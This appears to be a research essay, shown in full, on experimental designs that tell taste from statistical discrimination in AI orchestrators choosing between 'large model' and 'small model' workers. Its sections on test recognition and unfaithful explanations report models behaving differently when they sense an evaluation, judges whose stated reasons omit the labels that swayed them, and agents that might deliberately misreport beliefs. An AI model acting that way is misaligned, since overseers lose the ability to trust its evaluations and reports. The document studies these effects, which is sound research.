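Suppose an orchestrator has seen a large and a small model each fix 180 of 200 bugs, but still pays noticeably more for the large one. The gap in pay is wider than Bayes' rule would leave under any ordinary prior, but it may not reflect a taste for large models. The label could predict a quality that the record doesn't measure. The orchestrator could doubt the record or neglect it. It could also be following a rule about whom to favour, picking whichever option comes first, or behaving differently because it has recognised that it is being tested. A researcher can check each explanation by changing one part of the experiment and seeing whether the gap changes.

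### Missing qualities and doubtful records

The label "human" may have predicted sympathy in the call-centre experiment, and "small model" may predict untidy code. A researcher can add a suspected quality to the record, but the label may still predict others that are not listed. It therefore helps to reward the agent only for the measured quality. For example, the prompt could say that the agent earns points if the repaired program passes a set of tests, and nothing for speed or tidiness. If the gap shrinks, the label was probably predicting something that no longer earns points. The experiment should also include both weak and strong records, because Heckman and Siegelman showed that a hidden quality that varies more in one group can produce a gap even if its average is the same in both.

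The agent may also disbelieve the record. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) compares networks of AI agents to a used-car market in which buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones. Agents that advertise their own abilities can unintentionally overstate them because they misjudge themselves, so an orchestrator is right to discount such claims. But if it discounts both models' records equally, it relies more on its prior beliefs about the labels, and so still rates the two models differently.

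To measure how much of the gap comes from doubt about the worker's figures, a researcher can show the agent the same figures in every run, but present them as the worker's own claim in some runs and with proof in others, for instance by letting the agent rerun the tests on the worker's past fixes. The part of the gap that disappears when the agent has proof was due to doubt.

### Too little weight, or too much

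A researcher can detect evidence neglect by varying the length of the record and comparing the observed gap with the gap Bayes' rule predicts. People seem to neglect evidence about AI. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants who delegated work to an AI changed their estimates in the right direction, but only half as far as Bayes' rule prescribes.

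Language models often make the opposite mistake. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) found that models choosing which experiments to run overreacted to new results. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) found roughly Bayesian updating, except that weak evidence arriving after strong evidence sharply lowered the models' estimates. Researchers should therefore test whether each model neglects new evidence rather than assume that it does.

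Overreaction to early results can also look like a preference. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), language models repeatedly chose between two peers, one of which succeeded half the time, while the other's success rate varied between 10% and 90%. The models tended to give one peer nearly all the work, even when both succeeded equally often, apparently because they committed to one after a few noisy results. A researcher who watched a single run could mistake luck for a strong preference. Averaging over many runs with the labels exchanged removes the luck, but overreaction can still amplify a small bias. If a tiny difference in priors decides the first choice and an early success then settles the rest, the average label gap will be much larger than that difference.

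The way a record is divided into groups can also change how much weight a model gives it. Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models*, changed only how they grouped the evidence. Wrongly splitting one group into several raised the measured effect by 10 to 33 percentage points, depending on the model and setting. A record of 200 tasks shown as twenty batches of ten might therefore count for more than the same record shown as a single total. Researchers who vary a record's length should keep the number of groups fixed.

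### Rules, positions and signs of a test

A model may believe that a label is informative but consider it wrong to act on it. *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) repeated with language models some studies in which people judged men and women and then rated someone who reasoned by Bayes' rule. GPT-4o's and Claude's own estimates were close to Bayesian, yet Claude gave that person the lowest rating for fairness every time. The match with Bayes' rule is weak evidence of Bayesian reasoning, because almost all the models' answers implied that the evidence was conclusive. Bayes' rule then gives certainty whatever the prior, so a model could match it without combining prior and evidence. The fairness ratings still suggest that a norm can keep a model's choices from following its beliefs.

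A norm can equally create a gap, as it may have done with the distressed callers. Telling the agent that the company has no such rule may not remove a habit learned in training, so a researcher can also compare the results for "human" and "AI" with those for labels that few norms cover, such as "small model" and "large model".

Position bias is easier to deal with. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) found that models playing simple games were more likely to choose the best action when it was lettered A than when it was lettered B, even after accounting for their beliefs about the opponent. Stating that belief in the prompt reduced the bias. A label swap controls for this bias only if it moves the labels and nothing else. Exchanging two whole entries on a list also changes which label comes first.

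It is harder to rule out that the models recognized they were being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) had twelve models rate transcripts of tests and of real use. Given one of each, the weakest models would rate the test as more test-like about 76% of the time, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, would do so 89% of the time. The study measured whether models can tell tests from real use when asked, but not whether they consider the question unprompted or act on the answer.

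Showing a model two labels side by side seems to reveal that it is being tested. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), models described 89% of profile sets as tests of fairness or bias when the profiles were shown together with an obvious demographic contrast. The figure was 2% when the contrast was camouflaged and zero when models were shown one profile at a time. It was also 89% for sets that differed only in an irrelevant attribute, so the models may have been responding to the comparison itself.

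The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise that they are being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values affect their answers, greatly reduced the bias by adding a note to each prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which models that remarked on being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. The note in *Value Leakage* may have worked mainly as a request to be careful. In either case, such a note is easy to add to a label experiment as a check. If it changes the gap between labels, the gap measured without it could also depend on how much the set-up resembles a test.

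A model's recognition that it is being tested matters less if real use looks the same. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that a task that itself prompts a model to think about tests would also do so in deployment. An experiment can reasonably present a list of labelled agents to an orchestrator that normally chooses from one.

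### Asking the agent what it expects

The definition of taste holds expected payoff fixed, so a researcher needs to know what the agent expects. The direct way to find out is to show the agent the worker's label and record and ask for the probability that the worker will fix the next bug. In a separate session, the agent sees the same information and decides whether to hire the worker. Asking people about their beliefs can influence what they do next, but a language model starts each session afresh, so its earlier answer can't influence its hiring decision.

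The researcher can then score the prediction against what happens. A common choice is the quadratic rule, which subtracts a penalty of (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the stated probability and *y* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. An agent that believes the chance is 80% expects a penalty of 0.16 if it says so and 0.20 if it says 60%. An agent that tries to maximize its score should therefore report its true belief, but it is unclear whether language models try to maximize their scores. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, compared predictions with and without such a rule. For GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, the rule changed the answers about as little as asking again did. It changed Llama 4 Scout's answers substantially more.

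Once the researcher has the agent's predictions, they can hold them fixed by choosing records that make them equal. The Bayesian agent in the earlier table expects a large model with no record to fix 80% of bugs, and expects the same of a small model that has fixed 18 of 20. If it has to choose between these two for a single bug, it should be indifferent, and a consistent preference for the large model would suggest a taste. The researcher can also tell the agent each model's probability of success, or measure the agent's predictions and include them in a regression.

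### Whether the stated prediction drives the choice

All three methods could fail if a model states one belief and acts on another. *Confident at the moment of action* (2026) found that when models played a chess variant with hidden information, their moves did not always match their stated beliefs. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models often stated their uncertainty accurately but did not act on it, even when mistakes carried severe penalties.

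The link is much closer in stronger models. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked nine models 16 questions about each of 1,500 cases, 500 each on kidney disease, the deduction game Werewolf and social science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision. They tested whether a single hidden number per case, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, could predict the model's answers. For the best models, this number predicted the answers well, and one stated probability captured over 90% of its predictive power. Weaker models had less coherent beliefs, and their stated probabilities summarized those beliefs less well.

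Weaker models also changed their decisions when Smolin and Wilder described the same payoffs differently. When the decision was framed as a bet, these models often acted only at a higher probability. This shift wouldn't affect a label gap if it were the same for both labels, but researchers should use the same framing throughout in case it isn't.

Even a strong model's beliefs vary somewhat from one run to the next. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about a case several times, the line of reasoning explained about half the variation in the probabilities the models then gave. A prediction from a separate session is therefore best treated as an estimate of the model's average belief, and the researcher should collect many such predictions.

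Yamin and colleagues tested for unstated beliefs more directly. In four medical tasks, models gave the probability that a patient had a condition and, separately, chose a diagnosis or declined to make one. If the stated probability captured all of a model's information about the patient's condition, also using its choice would not improve predictions of who was ill. In all 16 combinations of model and task, the choice contained extra information. Using it reduced the error in predicting the illness by about 5% on average for GPT-5 and DeepSeek R1, and by 15% for Llama 4 Scout.

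This test can't separate taste from belief on its own, because it assumes that a model's preferences depend only on the action and the outcome. A taste for a label violates that assumption. If an agent had a taste for large models, and those models were better than it said, its choices would predict success and the test would count the taste as an unstated belief. Passing the test is also limited evidence of honest reporting. Yamin and colleagues note that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could pass while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

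Giving a model the correct probability helps show whether its mistakes come from its beliefs or from how it acts on them. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used problems with a known correct probability and a stated penalty for each kind of mistake. When given the probability, GPT-5.5 reliably chose the best action if it could reason first, and did so 87% to 90% of the time if it couldn't. The mistakes it made with reasoning when it wasn't given the probability may therefore have come from acting on a different belief from the one it reported. In further experiments, training on beliefs didn't necessarily improve decisions, and training on decisions improved them without improving beliefs.

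In a label experiment, the researcher could tell the agent that each worker has an 80% chance of fixing the bug. If the agent still favoured one label, that would be strong evidence of taste-based discrimination, provided that the agent handles unlabelled versions correctly and accepts the 80% figure. An agent that expects less from the small model could still discount the figure for that worker.

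### Explanations that never mention the label

Research on language models as judges shows why it is unsafe to rely on an agent's explanation of its choice, even though this would be simpler than measuring its beliefs. If the agent wrote that it chose the large model because large models fix more bugs, a researcher might conclude that it was discriminating statistically even if it was not.

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, had six models choose the better text in 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of stories, and briefly explain each choice. After each pair, the models read a sentence about each text, for example that a human author or a large language model had written it. The researchers then swapped these labels without changing the texts. The study came out in February 2026, but the models it tested, such as GPT-4o and Claude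 3 Haiku, are much older.

The table covers the stories. A shift of 16 means the judge chose the first story 16 percentage points more often when it had the favoured label than when the second story had it. The last column gives the highest rate at which the judge's explanations mentioned any of the three kinds of label.

| Judge | Human over language model | Written in 2025 over 1950 | Educated over uneducated author | Highest mention rate |
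|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 16 | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 | 9 | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 45 | 31 | 35 | 6.5% |
| Qwen3 235B | 25 | 29 | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25 | 71 | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 11 | 14 | 46 | 5.5% |

All the mention rates in the table come from the education labels. At most 1.5% of explanations mentioned the source of a story, and at most 2% mentioned the source of a factual answer. Marioriyad and colleagues describe a ranking of sources in which experts come first, followed by other humans, language models and unknown sources. The evidence for putting experts first comes from GPT-4o, whose shift on factual questions was 18 points for an expert over an unknown source and 7 for a human over an unknown source. With only 100 pairs, shifts as small as 6 or 7 points may partly be noise.

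Labels for the author's gender and ethnicity had small and inconsistent effects. On the factual questions, 46% of Qwen3's explanations and 25% of Gemma 3's mentioned ethnicity, although the models' shifts were only −3 and 0 respectively. Whether an explanation mentions the label is therefore poor evidence of whether the label influenced the answer.

The format made the judges unlikely to mention the author, because they had to give their verdict before their reason and the prompt asked why the chosen text was better. The study shows that such explanations miss real causes, but it doesn't show that the judges were hiding anything.

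Its judges may also have used the labels as evidence of quality. Averaged over all labels and judges, the shift was larger for stories (23 points) than for factual answers (18 points). Phelps's model predicts this difference if judges find stories harder to assess, because they would then rely more on the label. But a fixed taste would also change more verdicts on stories if the judges saw less difference between the stories than between the factual answers.

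In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) studied models that wrote out their reasoning while making decisions on hiring, loans and university admissions. They changed one detail of an application at a time and looked for details that affected decisions but that models rarely gave as a reason. Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants from minority religions, and cited religion in only 12% of the cases where its decision changed. Given two applications with identical finances, it called the applicant's debts an insurmountable concern in one and said that good credit outweighed them in the other.

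Similarly, a label could lead an orchestrator to call the same record "too short" for a small model and "encouraging" for a large one. Its stated reason would then concern competence even if the cause was a taste. A researcher can still use the explanation to decide what to test next. If an agent rejects the small model and gives the short record as its reason, the researcher can supply a longer one and see whether the decision changes.

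### One experiment for several explanations

A single experiment can separate many of these causes. In each run, an agent with a bug to fix considers one worker, labelled "large model" or "small model". It can instead use a fallback tool that costs 50 points and fixes half of all bugs. The agent names the highest fee it would pay for the worker. The experimenter then draws a fee at random, and the agent hires the worker at that fee if it is no higher than the agent's limit. This gives the agent no reason to misstate its limit. Showing one worker at a time avoids a side-by-side comparison of the labels.

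The researcher varies four things:

- the label
- the length of the worker's record, at 0, 20 or 200 tasks
- whether the agent can verify the record
- whether the agent earns 100 points only if the bug gets fixed, or 100 points either way

Verification applies only to workers with a record, so there are five record conditions and 20 combinations of label and record. Some records show a 70% pass rate and others 90%, so predictions vary for reasons other than the label. In separate sessions, the agent predicts each worker's chance of success, and the researcher averages these predictions for each combination.

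When only a fix pays, an agent that maximises its expected points will pay a fee up to its predicted percentage, such as 80 points for a worker it expects to succeed 80% of the time. When the outcome makes no difference to its earnings, it will pay up to 50 points for any worker, the same as for the tool. The regression is:

*F* = α + θ*C* + μ*P* + λ(*C* × *P*) + τ*L* + κ(*C* × *L*) + δ(*n* × *L*)

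*F* is the highest fee, and *P* is the predicted chance of success in percentage points. *C* is 1 if only a fix pays, *L* is 1 if the label is "large model", and *n* is the number of tasks in the record.

| Coefficient | Meaning | Value for an agent with no taste |
|---|---|---|
| α | Fee for a small model when success doesn't pay | 50 |
| θ | Change in the baseline fee when success pays | −50 |
| μ | Value of predicted success when success doesn't pay | 0 |
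| λ | Extra value of predicted success when success pays | 1 |
| τ | Effect of the label when success doesn't pay | 0 |
| κ | Extra effect of the label when success pays, with the prediction held fixed | 0 |
| δ | Change in the label's effect with each task in the record | 0 |

Strictly, α is the fee at a predicted chance of zero, and τ is the label's effect for workers without a record. If μ is above zero, the agent is ignoring the payoff rule, perhaps because it has learned to favour working code whatever the prompt says. A τ above zero suggests a taste or a rule. A positive κ is more ambiguous, because it could also reflect a belief that the agent didn't report. If τ is positive and δ is negative, the label may be losing influence only because it makes up less of a longer prompt.

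Errors in the predictions can produce a false κ. Suppose noise cuts λ from 1 to 0.5 for a Bayesian agent whose label gap averages 7 points across the five record conditions. The regression would then attribute only half of that gap to the predictions and the other 3.5 points to the label itself. τ is better evidence of taste than κ because the same noise can't create a false τ. When success doesn't pay, predictions have no effect on this agent's fees.

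A second regression models the prediction *P* as a function of the label, the length of the record, whether the agent can verify the record, and the interactions between these variables. The researcher uses it to estimate the gap in predictions between labels in each record condition, and compares that gap with the Bayesian one.

### Three invented agents

The data below are invented. In them, the Bayesian agent and the slow agent both start with the earlier priors, which have means of 80% for a large model and 60% for a small one. Each prior carries the weight of ten tasks. The predicted gap is the difference in expected success between the labels, and the fee gap is the difference in the highest fee when success pays. Both gaps are in points.

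| Record | Bayesian agent: both gaps | Constant agent: predicted gap | Constant agent: fee gap | Slow agent: both gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.0 | 0 | 8 | 20.0 |
| 20 tasks, unverified | 6.7 | 0 | 8 | 16.7 |
| 20 tasks, verified | 6.7 | 0 | 8 | 10.0 |
| 200 tasks, unverified | 1.0 | 0 | 8 | 6.7 |
| 200 tasks, verified | 1.0 | 0 | 8 | 1.8 |

When success doesn't pay, the fee gap is 0 for the Bayesian and slow agents and 8 for the constant agent.

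The Bayesian agent's fees follow its predictions exactly, so τ and κ are zero, and its predictions change at the Bayesian rate. The researcher can conclude that it discriminates statistically, with no sign of taste, neglect or doubt about the record. The data don't show whether its priors are accurate.

For the constant agent, τ is 8. It expects the same success from both labels but pays 8 points more for the large model, even when success earns it nothing. Evidence neglect and doubt about the record can't explain this gap, because both affect payments only by changing the agent's predictions. The researcher still has to check whether the agent is following an instruction, by repeating the experiment with a prompt that says the company has no preference between models. If the gap stays at 8 points, the agent has a taste in the behavioural sense.

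The slow agent has the same coefficients in the fee regression as the Bayesian agent, so it shows no taste-based discrimination either. The two differ only in their predictions. With an unverified record of 20 tasks, the slow agent's gap is 10 points wider than the Bayesian agent's. Verifying the record removes the 6.7 points that were due to doubt about it and leaves 3.3.

Evidence neglect could explain the remaining 3.3 points, but so could a firmer prior. An agent with a prior worth ten tasks that counts each verified task as half a task makes the same predictions, at any record length, as a Bayesian whose prior is worth 20 tasks. To separate the two explanations, the researcher could supply the prior by telling the agent how success rates vary among large and small models. If the agent still updated too slowly, it would be neglecting the evidence.

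A constant fee gap can have causes other than taste. The next table, also invented, shows four agents that all pay 8 points more for the large model when success is rewarded, regardless of the length of the record.

| Predicted gap | Fee gap when success doesn't pay | What the researcher can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | A taste, or a rule that favours large models |
| 8 | 0 | Statistical discrimination by an agent that learns nothing from longer records |
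| 0 | 0 | An unreported belief, or a taste that applies only when the result matters |
| 8 | 8 | Probably an agent that ignores the payoff rule, if μ is close to 1 |

The choices in the main condition are the same under all four explanations, so a researcher who recorded only those choices could not tell which explanation was correct.

The number of runs needed depends on which effect the researcher is looking for. Suppose an agent's highest fee varies between runs with a standard deviation of 10 points, and the researcher wants an effect to be three times its standard error. Detecting the constant agent's 8 points would then take about 30 runs per label. Detecting the slow agent's excess would take about 160 runs per label with 20 verified tasks, where the excess is 3.3 points, and about 2,400 with 200 verified tasks, where it is 0.9 points. Shorter records are therefore best for finding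 slow updating. Long records are best for finding a taste, because little of the prior's influence remains.
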